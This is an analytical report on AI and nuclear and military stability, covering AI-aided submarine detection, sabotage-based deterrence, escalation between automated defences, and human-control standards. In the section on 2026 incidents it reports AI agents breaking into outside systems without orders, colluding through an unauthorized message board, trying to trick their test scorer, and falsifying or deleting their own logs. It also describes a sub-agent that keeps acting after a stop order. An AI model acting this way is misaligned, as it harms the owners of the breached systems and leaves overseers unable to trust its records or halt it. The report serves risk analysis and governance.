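Qi wants no-first-use pledges, including mutual ones, to help keep deterrence stable. Since its first nuclear test in 1964, China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first. The United States has made no such promise, partly because it wants the option of using nuclear weapons first to defend its allies. If both made the pledge, the stronger state would promise not to launch a disarming nuclear strike, and the weaker one would promise not to fire its missiles early.

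A pledge not to use nuclear weapons first would not cover a disarming strike with conventional weapons. This is a serious gap if AI makes it easier to find truck-mounted launchers, because an accurate conventional missile can destroy them. The state under attack would have to break its pledge or lose its deterrent. Nobody can verify a promise about future behaviour, though governments could make the pledge more believable by storing some warheads away from their missiles. A further pledge not to attack each other's nuclear forces with any weapon would address the danger more directly.

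### Will the oceans become transparent?

The task of keeping missile submarines hidden "may be insuperable", according to the title of an Australian report introduced by ANU School of Cybernetics' *Will science and technology make the oceans transparent* (2020). David Stupples, a professor of electronic engineering in London, is more confident. He expects AI and new sensors to end the submarine's ability to move unseen, but thinks this could either increase or reduce stability.

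The most recent technical assessment, *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (Sanchez, 2026), is much more sceptical. It examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI, and found that only using AI to process passive sonar offered a real, though incremental, improvement in detection. It concluded that none of these technologies poses a meaningful near-term threat to missile submarines that can survive today.

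Some countries' submarines are safer than others' today. Stefanick (2025) explains that Russia and China keep their missile submarines fairly close to home because American attack submarines can detect them more easily and might pick them up as they leave port. Their bases are also near the territory of American allies, who can watch the exits. Because Russia and China cannot rely on the open ocean to hide their submarines, they have to make nearby waters dangerous for searchers. A small improvement in sonar could therefore matter more to China than to the United States.

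On land, the hider can use AI too. Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) treat hiding versus finding as one of four basic military competitions that AI could reshape. If our country with 100 launchers added 400 convincing decoys, an attacker who could not tell the decoys from the launchers would need 1,000 warheads to aim two at every possible target. Convincing decoys are hard to make, though, because they have to look right to cameras and radar and give off plausible heat and radio signals.

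Other writers expect AI to make a first strike more affordable. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* forecasts that by the mid-2030s AI-assisted research could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware to about a tenth. The leading country could then afford enough sensors and weapons to make a disarming strike realistic. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* estimates that reaching that point would take two to five years once a country had a large enough lead in AI. The defender would invent countermeasures, but the attacker could overcome them faster.

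This is consistent with Sanchez, who was concerned with the near term. It requires a large and lasting AI lead, factories able to use it, and armed forces that can quickly adopt what the factories produce. Perry World House regards military organisations as slow to adopt new technology. However, a government that expected to lose its deterrent within five years would have a motive to act before then, and the obvious target would be the rival's AI.

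### Deterrence by sabotage

A preventive attack is one meant to stop a rival from growing stronger. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes that states could use the threat of such attacks to keep the peace. The paper defines superintelligence as AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) restated the argument in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics. If only one state had superhuman AI scientists, it could develop new weapons faster than anyone else, perhaps including some that would defeat its rivals' nuclear forces. The rivals could not rely on a promise that it would use the AI peacefully, and they would also be in danger if it lost control of the AI. They would therefore have a strong reason to disable the project before it succeeded.

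The proposal calls the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. States would respond to a threatening project in steps, starting with covert sabotage of its training runs. They could then move to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres, and finally wider hostilities. Each step is meant to give the rival a chance to stop. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), some version of this standoff may be the default, but it would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and could sabotage it.

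MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, but it threatens an attack on a project before it is finished rather than retaliation after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. This comparison gives their case little support. According to Perry World House, the American and Israeli efforts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities and force it to negotiate the programme away have not succeeded so far. Iran also has no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate, unlike China and the United States.

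Suppose a government sees a 40% chance that its rival will gain lasting dominance, and thinks an attack has a 50% chance of preventing that. The attack would then have a 20% chance of averting dominance, so to justify it, the government would have to believe that dominance would be more than five times as bad as the expected consequences of the attack. If the attack would probably only delay the rival, and has a 10% chance of preventing dominance, the threshold rises to 25 times.

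*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, presents a framework of the variables that shape decisions about whether to strike first. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* points out that uncertainty about what a rival's AI will be able to do may make the pressure to attack especially strong, but may also discourage leaders from taking great risks over a distant and unclear danger.

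### Unclear red lines

A threat deters only if the other side knows what would trigger it. The main red line in *Superintelligence Strategy* is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems conduct AI research without human help and design their own successors. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects that this line comes too late and is too hard to see. Companies automate their research a little at a time, so no single step clearly crosses the line. Training a model to write ordinary software also makes it better at AI research. Developers often cannot predict what a new model will be able to do, and a foreign spy agency would know less than they do.

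MAIM is supposed to solve part of this problem by giving states the leverage to demand inspections. MIRI finds the argument circular because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat, but has to make a credible threat before it gets them. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also raises the difficulty of observing a rival's progress.

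Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence has never required exact red lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. States could start with a rough line and clarify it through talks. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to disrupt it.

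The power grid example is weaker than it seems because a blackout is obvious to everyone, even if nobody knows how large it must be to provoke retaliation, while automated research happens inside a company's computers, where outsiders may not see it. If progress is very gradual, no single month's progress justifies an attack, and if it takes only days, there is no time to attack. MAIM works best if the dangerous stage lasts for months and outsiders can recognise when it begins.

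### Hundreds of targets

Sabotage may also fail to stop a determined rival. Developers save copies of a model during training and can return to the last good copy. MIRI notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises the MIRI author had seen, American and Chinese teams sabotaged each other's AI projects and slowed them, but never halted them.

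If an attack destroys half of a country's computing power, a training run that would have taken 100 days takes about 200, as long as the remaining machines can share the work. To delay the run by a year, the attacker would have to destroy nearly four-fifths of the machines and keep the country from replacing them.

Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja stress that the largest AI projects are vulnerable. These projects' data centres cost billions of dollars and give off too much heat to be easily put underground, most laboratories have poor security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Hendrycks and Khoja are probably right that a state could do a great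 deal of damage. But most advanced chips come from Taiwan, so an attack on that supply would also hurt the attacker and might start a war.

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), which Hendrycks and Khoja quote, also objects that the threat of sabotage gives a state little reason to stop its project, because it loses the project either way. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat can still steer a rival away from the riskiest methods and force it to spend money on protection. This is a more modest benefit than preventing superintelligence. MIRI concludes that a threat strong enough to prevent superintelligence would have to include punishment beyond the AI project, with a much higher risk of uncontrolled escalation.

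### Escalation and the case for resilience

Mazarr most fears a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side studying the other's progress for signs that it must attack. A state that expected sabotage would also want to finish building a superintelligence quickly and secretly, because the completed system might be able to prevent the attack. Hendrycks and Khoja say that critics blame their proposal, MAIM, for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create. They argue that MAIM would reduce those dangers by adding warnings, talks and inspections to a contest in which states would otherwise attack without agreed rules.

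That defence works for the talks and inspections, which few critics oppose. It is less convincing for the threats, because a state that publicly promises to attack under certain conditions has to prepare to do so, and its rival will see the preparations. The victim may also misjudge how much of an escalation an attack is. According to IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, the proposal's targets could include the energy supply of data centres. Malicious software in a power station might be meant to stop a training run, but the officers who find it could mistake it for preparation to black out a city before a war.

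Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many uneven steps, none of which would give one country absolute dominance. His strategy combines the promise with better intelligence on AI progress, enough investment to avoid falling far behind, and above all resilience, which includes hiding, dispersing and hardening AI facilities. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour resilience. They want the United States to be able to withstand a rival's advances whoever leads the race, much as secure missile forces stabilised the Cold War.

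The two approaches lead to opposite advice about protecting data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening AI projects in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation, since MAIM depends on the projects remaining vulnerable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly warns that if the projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would be left, and the situation would be dangerously unstable. Mazarr thinks a rival would have less reason to attack well-protected projects.

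Secure nuclear forces would weaken the case for a preventive attack under either approach. If Sanchez is right about submarines, a country that fell behind in AI could still retaliate against an attempt to conquer or destroy it, so it would have less reason to bomb a data centre. But retaliatory missiles would not protect it from economic decline or from an AI system that its rival could no longer control.

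## Autonomous systems that start or widen a fight

A war could also begin without either government wanting one or anyone ordering the first shot. In September 2026, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, both members of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, published proposals for preventing this in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. The Straits Times reported that Jiang warned of an automated exchange between computer networks. One country's defensive AI could respond to suspicious activity, and the other country could mistake the response for an attack and retaliate before its officials understand what happened.

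### Two defences that attack each other

Suppose this happens between the United States and China during a dispute over Taiwan.

1. An American program that guards a naval supply network detects unusual traffic from a foreign server. A criminal gang is looking for passwords to sell, but the program classifies the traffic as a military intrusion.
2. The program has permission to disable the source of an attack, so it knocks the server offline. The gang had hijacked the server from a Chinese institute, and the Chinese armed forces also use it to pass on radar data.
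3. Chinese defensive software detects the loss of radar data and an intrusion from an American military address. It disables the computers at that address.
4. Some of those computers carry messages to American ships near Taiwan. The American program treats their loss as a second, larger attack and responds against more targets.
5. Duty officers in both countries receive their first alerts. Each sees what looks like an unprovoked attack by the other side's armed forces.

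Apart from the mistake about the gang, both programs worked as their designers intended. But the exchange can happen only if at least one program is allowed to act on computers outside its own network. A program that only blocks traffic and isolates its own machines gives the other side little to respond to. Neither country publishes the rules for its defensive software, so outsiders can't tell whether step 2 could happen today.

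Whether such an exchange dies out depends on how many new responses each response provokes. If every ten responses provoke nine more, an exchange that starts with ten will stop after about 100 responses. If every ten provoke eleven, it will never stop by itself. At two seconds a round, a round will contain about 117 times as many responses after 100 seconds as it did at the start. A small change in either program's settings could turn the first case into the second. Because the number of new responses depends on both programs, neither country can find it by testing only its own.

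The Brookings glossary's definition of a crisis covers both a technological chain reaction that governments cannot stop quickly and a use of military AI that leaves them unsure which actions will escalate. The example could meet the chain-reaction condition from step 4, even though no machine has broken down. It could meet the uncertainty condition as early as step 2, when an American military system disables part of a Chinese radar network and neither government knows why. If engineers switch off both programs at step 5, the chain reaction ends, but the two presidents still have to decide what to do without being sure which actions will escalate.

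Both conditions require an AI-powered military asset. If a private company's AI agent had disabled the Chinese server, the definition would not apply until a military system became involved.

### Weapons that meet at sea and in the air

Physical weapons could also set each other off. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a scenario set in 2030 that Jacquelyn Schneider ran at a CNAS workshop. In it, China was holding live-fire exercises in the Spratly Islands, the United States had sent ships and aircraft to support the Philippines, and both sides had deployed large numbers of autonomous craft. The project treated remotely piloted and autonomous craft as one category because the difference is in the software, which a rival cannot check from a distance.

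Remotely piloted craft may also become autonomous during a fight. Each side would probably jam the other's communications, and many of these craft would then start to operate on their own. Jamming could leave dozens of armed boats without human control, even though the commander who ordered it might consider it a mild step because it kills nobody.

The workshop also considered whether states should declare that their armed autonomous systems would "shoot second", or fire only if fired upon. This works as long as each system can correctly detect when it has been fired upon. If an autonomous boat mistakes a signal flare for an attack and fires at a boat from another fleet, the second boat can return fire under the same policy. The two fleets could then start fighting even though both meant to shoot second.

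*AI and International Security*, Puscas's report for the UN's disarmament research institute, describes a scenario in which an air-defence battery mistakes an unusual glare on the horizon for a missile attack and starts launching interceptors eight seconds later. Other states' warning systems detect the interceptors, and their governments may order counterattacks. The battery's mistake is plausible, since Soviet satellites mistook sunlight for missiles in 1983. The counterattack depends more on geography, because a neighbour's radar close to the border might mistake short-range interceptors for an attack, but a radar across an ocean would be unlikely to.

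*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American advocacy group ARI, recommends giving a human at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous system uses lethal force. But it would exempt time-critical defensive systems, which probably include a battery like this one.

Puscas divides unintentional escalation into accidental escalation, which results from a misstep or the incorrect use of a weapon, and inadvertent escalation, which results from a deliberate act. The interceptor launch would be accidental. The cyber exchange combines the two, because the American program misidentified the gang but its designers had deliberately allowed it to strike back. Testing can reduce accidental escalation. To prevent inadvertent escalation, a government also has to know what its rival considers significant.

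### The Patriot in 2003

The closest real cases are three incidents involving the American Patriot air-defence system, all within two weeks during the invasion of Iraq. In the first, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado. In the second, equipment aboard an American F-16 warned the pilot that a radar had locked on to the aircraft. The pilot fired at and hit the radar, which belonged to a Patriot battery. In the third, on 2 April, another Patriot crew mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a missile and shot it down, killing the pilot.

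CNAS (2026) points out that people were in the loop for both shootdowns. The armed forces then sidelined the Patriot, which they could do because Iraq's air force was not flying and there were few Iraqi missiles. A country under heavy missile attack could not switch off its air defences after two mistakes.

The F-16 incident most resembles the cyber example, because one side's automated equipment prompted the other to fire. It went no further because both sides were American and could quickly find out what had happened, whereas a Chinese pilot who had just destroyed an American radar would have had no one on the American side to contact.

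Uncrewed weapons can also make a crisis easier to contain, because nobody dies when one is lost. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Trump approved a retaliatory strike but called it off, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would have been disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Puscas notes that accidental wars and inadvertent escalation have been relatively rare, because people under great tension have usually looked for a way to avoid war. Autonomous weapons would weaken this protection mainly by giving people less time to look for an alternative to war.

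### The stock-market crash of 6 May 2010

Financial markets offer a well-studied example of automated systems triggering one another. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, a fund manager's program began selling futures contracts worth about 4.1 billion dollars. It set its pace by trading volume and ignored the price. High-frequency traders' programs bought contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume, so the fund manager's program sold faster. In one 14-second period these traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts, but their net purchases were only about 200. The Dow Jones index was at one point down almost 1,000 points, or 9%, but recovered more than half the loss within about half an hour.

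As in the cyber example, the trouble came from how the programs interacted. An automatic rule at the Chicago exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds, and prices soon began to recover. The exchange could stop all the traders at once, and stock exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades. In a clash between American and Chinese forces, however, nobody would have the authority to pause both sides, and losses such as a sunk ship could not be undone.

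Markets also have a natural brake, because low prices attract buyers, whereas a weakened navy may attract another attack. The comparison with markets overstates the danger of weapons in one respect, since a drone boat with two missiles can fire only twice. Cyberattacks have no such limit, so the comparison fits them better.

US regulators had access to detailed trading records and still took almost five months to publish their explanation of the crash.

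### Four explanations for one attack

Sisson writes that an autonomous system might attack without orders if it malfunctions, exceeds its instructions or comes under an outsider's control. A government that has just lost its radar network to an attack also has to consider that its rival may have ordered it.

| Explanation | Example | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | A faulty update makes a defensive program classify the radar network as hostile | The update and its test records |
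| Action beyond the task | An agent with orders to protect a fleet disables the radar that tracks it | The agent's instructions and activity log |
| Compromise by an enemy | A third country's spies take over the agent and choose the target | Traces of the intruder in the agent's system |
| Deliberate attack | An admiral orders it | The order |

Each case may look the same to the victim, who sees that the radar data stopped after commands arrived from a rival's military network. Most of the evidence that would distinguish the explanations is in the rival's computers and offices. The victim can try to steal it, which takes time, or ask for it without knowing whether the answer is true.

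Evidence that is equally likely under every explanation can't make any of them more probable, so officials will rely on what they already believed about the rival. In a quiet year they may suspect a fault, but if two fleets are facing each other near Taiwan, they are more likely to suspect that the rival ordered it.

The sender may not know the cause either. Puscas points out that an AI system can act very differently from how its commander would have, even when it isn't malfunctioning, so even engineers may disagree about whether it was faulty. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) counts poor reliability in unfamiliar environments among the new risks of AI-powered weapons, and a crisis is likely to produce such environments. INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, warns that attribution can become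 harder and escalation more likely when forces act on data that an AI system has validated recursively, in effect by checking it against its own assumptions.

An accident that did not involve AI shows how long an explanation can take. On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile that landed in Pakistan. The missile killed nobody, and Pakistan did not fire back. Two days later India acknowledged the launch and blamed a technical malfunction. In August it dismissed three air force officers for not following procedure. Even with only one missile to investigate, India took more than five months to announce that people were at fault.

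### What AI agents did in 2026

In July 2026 AI agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers, although nobody had told them to. OpenAI had been testing the hacking ability of agents built on its models, in an environment meant to isolate them. The research groups METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, according to TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*. The agents had been trying to trick the program that scored their test. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot".

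Hugging Face later counted more than 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026). The known damage was limited. Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that the intruder had accessed some internal datasets and several credentials, but that it had found no evidence of tampering with the models it offers to the public. Fortune (2026) confirmed that the agents also reached the systems of another technology company, Modal Labs.

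When Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, it knew that an autonomous agent was responsible but not whose agent it was, and it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. OpenAI identified itself five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The head of Hugging Face said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, but a government would find it harder to believe this of a military rival.

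The agents had also found ways to falsify or delete their own transcripts. An investigator would normally start with an agent's log to find out whether it had exceeded its instructions. If the agent can change the log, even an honest government might give its rival a false explanation.

Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, the American broadcaster VOA reported. This came closer to an international incident, because an American company's software had entered a foreign government's system. But Australia is a close ally of the United States, and a health portal is not part of a nuclear warning system.

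The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in August that agents had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs of a cyber evaluation. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to win approval, but a human maintainer refused. The institute found no real-world harm. It stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of detecting unusual data transfers, according to *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review. The article also covers an October report by the AI company Anthropic on unintended actions by its Claude models, several of which happened in regular use rather than in tests. In one case, a model submitted a sensitive form on a real website.

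### From civilian agents to military ones

These cases show that an agent with a limited task can attack outside systems without a human order, and that many agents can do so together, but not how often a military agent would. Hacking tests are meant to draw out hacking, and some of OpenAI's tasks were impossible to complete as set. The British institute had deliberately given its agents internet access, and the developers had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks.

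Conditions like these are rare in ordinary products, but a military cyber unit would want similar ones because it needs agents that are good at hacking, can reach outside networks and don't refuse to attack. The tests may therefore be closer to military use than to a customer's use of a chatbot. Even if only one run in a thousand led to an unauthorized action, a unit that ran a thousand agents a day would average one such action a day.

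Armed forces can also take precautions that a software company might not, such as keeping weapons and nuclear networks off the internet and requiring someone to arm a weapon physically. Separation from the internet helps but is not perfect. Stuxnet reached centrifuge controls that were not connected to the internet, and it also spread to computers far outside Iran, where it did little harm because its makers had programmed it to look for particular equipment. An agent that chooses its own route to a goal might not have such a precise limit.

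The July incident was also slower than the cyber example. An agent had been inside Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half days before the main attack, so better monitoring could have let people intervene in time. But in an exchange that escalates in 100 seconds, even officers who noticed at once would have almost no time to act.

A stop order may also fail to reach every part of a system. The Eurasia Review article describes a hypothetical military logistics operator who withdraws a program's authority to redirect shipments. The main screen confirms the order, but another agent that the program had given some of the work keeps issuing changes through a separate service. With hundreds of agents, an operator might have trouble even listing everything that needs to stop.

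There is no public evidence that a military AI agent has attacked another country without orders. This is somewhat reassuring, but less so than it would be for a civilian product, because both countries might keep such an incident secret.

### From an incident to nuclear use

The evidence is much stronger for the early steps towards a catastrophe than for the later ones.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
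| An AI agent attacks a system without orders | Documented in 2026, in civilian systems |
| The victim cannot promptly identify the sender | Documented at Hugging Face |
| Rival states' automated defences set each other off | Conjecture, with a partial analogy in the 2010 crash |
| An AI agent disrupts a nuclear command network | No publicly known case |
| A government retaliates for an attack that nobody ordered | Documented without AI, in a related form |
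| The retaliation leads to nuclear use | Conjecture |

The Gulf of Tonkin incident is a related case of mistaken retaliation. On the night of 4 August 1964, two American destroyers reported an attack by North Vietnamese boats, based largely on radar and sonar readings. The United States bombed North Vietnam the next day, and Congress soon authorized a wider war. Historians now generally agree that no attack took place that night. Misread sensors can therefore help widen a war, although American leaders already wanted to act against North Vietnam, and the war never became nuclear.

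An incident could involve nuclear weapons more directly if it affected the networks that control them. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* mentions work on AI for the cybersecurity of American nuclear command systems, although the Pentagon is concentrating on other uses. Defensive AI could therefore realistically be used near these networks, but it is unknown whether it would be allowed to strike back at an intruder. Sisson wants only humans to be able to start an AI-enabled attack on the other country's nuclear networks.

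A human would still have to decide whether to launch a missile after a network was disrupted. AI Frontiers considers authoritarian leaders especially unwilling to delegate that decision to another person or a machine. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission may order a launch. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* suggests adding automated "firebreaks" to command systems to block AI actions that lead to nuclear escalation. These would not stop a leader from ordering a launch in the belief that a rival had blinded the country's warning system to prepare for a first strike.

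That belief is the most plausible link between an autonomous incident and nuclear use, because it combines a false reading of the attack with fear for the country's missiles. But nobody has enough cases to estimate how often a serious incident would lead to a launch. If one in 10,000 did, the annual risk of nuclear use from this cause would be 0.01% with one serious incident a year and about 1% with a hundred. The events of 2026 are a reason to expect more incidents, but they provide almost no information about the fraction that would lead to a launch.

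## Which decisions must stay with humans

On 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also called for prudence in developing military AI, but named no other decision that must stay with humans. The nuclear agreement is still the clearest limit on military AI that the two countries share.

The agreement required little of either government, because neither had shown any wish for a machine that could launch missiles on its own. It is recorded in a sentence of a meeting summary, not in a treaty, and Biden left office two months later. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) calls it a "valuable first step". In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, two former American officials, Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire, discuss why it is only a starting point. The Arms Control Association's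 *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for security agreements that turn the broad principle into operational safeguards.

### What the 2024 statement leaves open

Experts paraphrase the statement differently. In the essays by Xiao and colleagues, Sun Chenghao describes a consensus that nuclear weapons must remain under human control. Colin Kahl describes a commitment to human control over decisions to use them, in his reply to Melanie Sisson in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a 2025 exchange between members of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue. If software sent missile trucks out of their bases without human approval, it would violate Sun's version because humans would no longer control the weapons, but not Kahl's, because nobody would have used them.

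Kahl's version is closer to what the presidents endorsed. Under it, a government could do everything in this table and still keep its word.

| Subject | What the statement would allow |
|---|---|
| Warning | Software decides whether satellite data show an attack, and tells the president |
| Targeting | Software chooses the targets in the war plans that the president can order |
| Delegation | A president lets a junior officer launch if the leaders are dead |
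| Attacks on NC3 | An AI agent disables a rival's warning network without orders |

The Biden administration had already gone further on warning in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which unilaterally committed the United States to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision on nuclear use. Britain and France made a similar commitment that year. "Informing" covers warning, but it is unclear which actions are critical. If software selects 20 satellite images out of 10,000 for an analyst to examine, it has in effect ruled out the other 9,980 without human review.

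Targeting raises a similar problem. A president who chooses between three war plans has clearly decided to use nuclear weapons. But software may have added a command bunker under a large city to one of the plans, and a president with a few minutes to choose is unlikely to check every target.

The statement also does not specify which human must decide, or when. A leader could switch on a system that fires if its sensors detect nuclear explosions and contact with the capital is lost. The leader arguably decided to launch under those conditions, but did so before being able to judge whether the sensors were right, and human control is supposed to protect that judgement.

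Each president made a promise about his own country's launch decisions, but neither promised not to interfere with the other's ability to make them. Kahl therefore proposes that both countries also promise not to use AI to tamper with each other's nuclear command, control and communications systems.

### Three standards for other weapons

For weapons that are not nuclear, the two governments lack even a shared sentence. Experts and diplomats often say that humans should keep "meaningful human control". The Brookings glossary takes its definition from a paper by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, which has three components:

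- operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon;
- they know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the attack is lawful;
- engineers have designed and tested the weapon, and the armed forces have trained its operators, so that people can control it effectively.

Official American policy avoids the phrase. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 instead requires engineers to design autonomous weapons so that the people in charge of them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must also review certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the armed forces receive them. The Pentagon issued the directive in 2012 and revised it in January 2023, and Qi Haotian still described it as the American rule in June 2026.

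The directive sets no minimum time or amount of information for "appropriate" human judgement. American diplomats have explained that the right level of judgement depends on the weapon and the situation, and that it doesn't require manual control. A commander can exercise judgement by deciding where, when and against what kind of target to use a weapon that then selects individual targets itself.

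China's standard comes from its list of five features that make an autonomous weapon unacceptable, including a deadly payload and learning that goes beyond what humans can predict. China would prohibit such weapons and regulate acceptable ones. CISS also quotes China's position that acceptable weapons must stay under human control, let people intervene at any time and comply with the laws of war.

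Many weapons fit neither the "unacceptable" nor the "acceptable" category in the Chinese position. A missile that picks its own target and cannot be stopped after launch is not "unacceptable" if it attacks only warships and never learns. But it is hardly "acceptable" either, since that would require people to be able to intervene at any time. The Chinese position does not settle whether to ban such a missile or regulate it.

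The Chinese experts interpret meaningful human control to mean that humans confirm the critical points of a mission, such as target verification, aiming and the moment before the strike, instead of relying only on predictions from sensors or software.

### Twenty seconds to approve a target

Suppose a targeting program labels a truck as a missile launcher and recommends a strike. The operator has 20 seconds to approve the strike. The table shows how the four wordings apply to this case and three variations.

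| Situation | US glossary | Directive 3000.09 | Chinese reading of human control | China's proposed ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The operator sees only the label and a score of 80% | Fails | Unclear | Passes, if any approval counts | Not banned |
| The operator has followed the truck for an hour and needs only to give final approval | Passes, with proper testing and training | Passes | Passes | Not banned |
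| The program fires after 20 seconds unless the operator stops it | Depends on what the operator knows | Can pass, often after senior review | Fails | Not banned |
| A commander chooses an area and a type of target, and the weapon attacks with no operator | Depends on what the commander knows | Can pass after senior review | Fails | Not banned |

The American glossary is stricter about what the operator must know. An operator who has only a label and a score has not made an informed decision, even if they approve the strike. The Chinese reading is stricter about approval because it requires a human to confirm the strike. A program that fires unless someone objects does not meet that requirement, even if the person watching it knows the target well.

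The first operator could also fail a strict reading of the Chinese wording, because someone with only a label is relying exclusively on the software. This depends on whether "confirmed by humans" means that a person checked the target or only that a person agreed.

China's proposed ban covers none of the four cases. In the first three, an operator can approve or stop a strike, which counts as human intervention, so they lack one of the five features the ban requires. The weapon in the last row attacks only one type of target, so it does not kill regardless of targets. An American diplomat who hears that China wants to prohibit unacceptable autonomous weapons could easily think the ban is much wider.

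No wording sets a minimum review time, and a minimum alone would not solve the problem. An operator who spends 20 seconds on each target, four times the five seconds that the advocacy group ARI recommends, can still approve 180 targets an hour. If the software is wrong about one target in twenty and the operator accepts every recommendation, perhaps through automation bias, nine of those strikes will hit the wrong target. Two minutes per target would allow 30 an hour, which a commander under attack may consider too few.

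IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* warns that such software can lead to misidentified targets and unintended escalation even where a human remains formally in control. It recommends clear human accountability, research to make the systems more reliable, purchasing standards and better training. Sun likewise writes in his reply to Sisson that in many systems that nominally keep a human in the loop, the person's role shrinks to formal approval or "symbolic oversight".

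Annett and Giordano (2026) argue in *Synthesized Command & Control* that asking a person to approve a particular strike comes far too late. People have more influence when they decide which kinds of target the software may look for, what evidence it must show and when it must stop. This is persuasive when an operator has 20 seconds and the software has already narrowed the options to yes or no. Final approval still has some value because nobody can foresee every mistake, and an operator may notice in a few seconds that a supposed launcher is a bus full of children.

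### Where a human should be in the loop

Sun would set different rules for different tasks. A system with a human in the loop waits for approval, one with a human on the loop acts unless its supervisor stops it, and one with the human out of the loop acts without supervision. He would strictly require a human in or on the loop for nuclear command and for identifying the targets of lethal attacks. Some intelligence and logistics systems could gradually run without constant human control, if people can check their reliability and trace what they did.

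A rule that allows a human on the loop in nuclear command is risky unless it distinguishes between the functions of nuclear command. A system that launches missiles unless an officer stops it would plainly violate the principle that Sun supports. The same arrangement would be much less alarming for a program that reroutes messages around a broken cable.

He allows intelligence systems more autonomy because they don't directly cause deaths, but a drone that tracks a rival's missile trucks can still threaten that rival's deterrent.

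### What to govern first

Governments cannot write rules for every military use of AI at once, so Sisson asks how the two countries could decide where to begin. She divides an AI-powered military crisis into four phases: initiation, action, effect and response. A crisis can start with a technical failure, such as a known type of error in a model, an error nobody can explain, or a signal distorted by natural causes. It can also start when a government disrupts or destroys something, whether on purpose, by accident or through someone who lacked authority.

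She does not rank these causes herself. She proposes three methods that the two governments could use to do so:

- multiply the probability of each kind of crisis by the seriousness of its effects;
- count the foreseeable scenarios in which each kind of system could cause a crisis;
- start with the systems closest to military use.

They could apply each method with or without giving priority to the systems that would do civilians the most harm.

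Multiplying probability by seriousness is the most familiar method, but Sisson points out that there is no widely accepted way to estimate the probabilities. Suppose that each year an attack on a nuclear warning network has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing 100 million deaths, and a clash between patrol drones has a 1 in 10 chance of causing 1,000. The expected toll is 10,000 deaths a year for the network and 100 for the drones, so the network comes first. But nobody has the data to tell whether the chance for the network is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 10 million, and at 1 in 10 million its expected toll falls to 10 and the drones come first.

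Counting scenarios avoids estimating probabilities, but the count depends on the analyst's imagination. An analyst who treats collisions by day and by night as separate scenarios will count twice as many. Starting with the systems closest to use is more practical, and would probably put drones ahead of AI agents in nuclear networks. Sun worries that this approach would miss an immature technology that is suddenly put to use, and suggests combining it with regular monitoring of new technologies.

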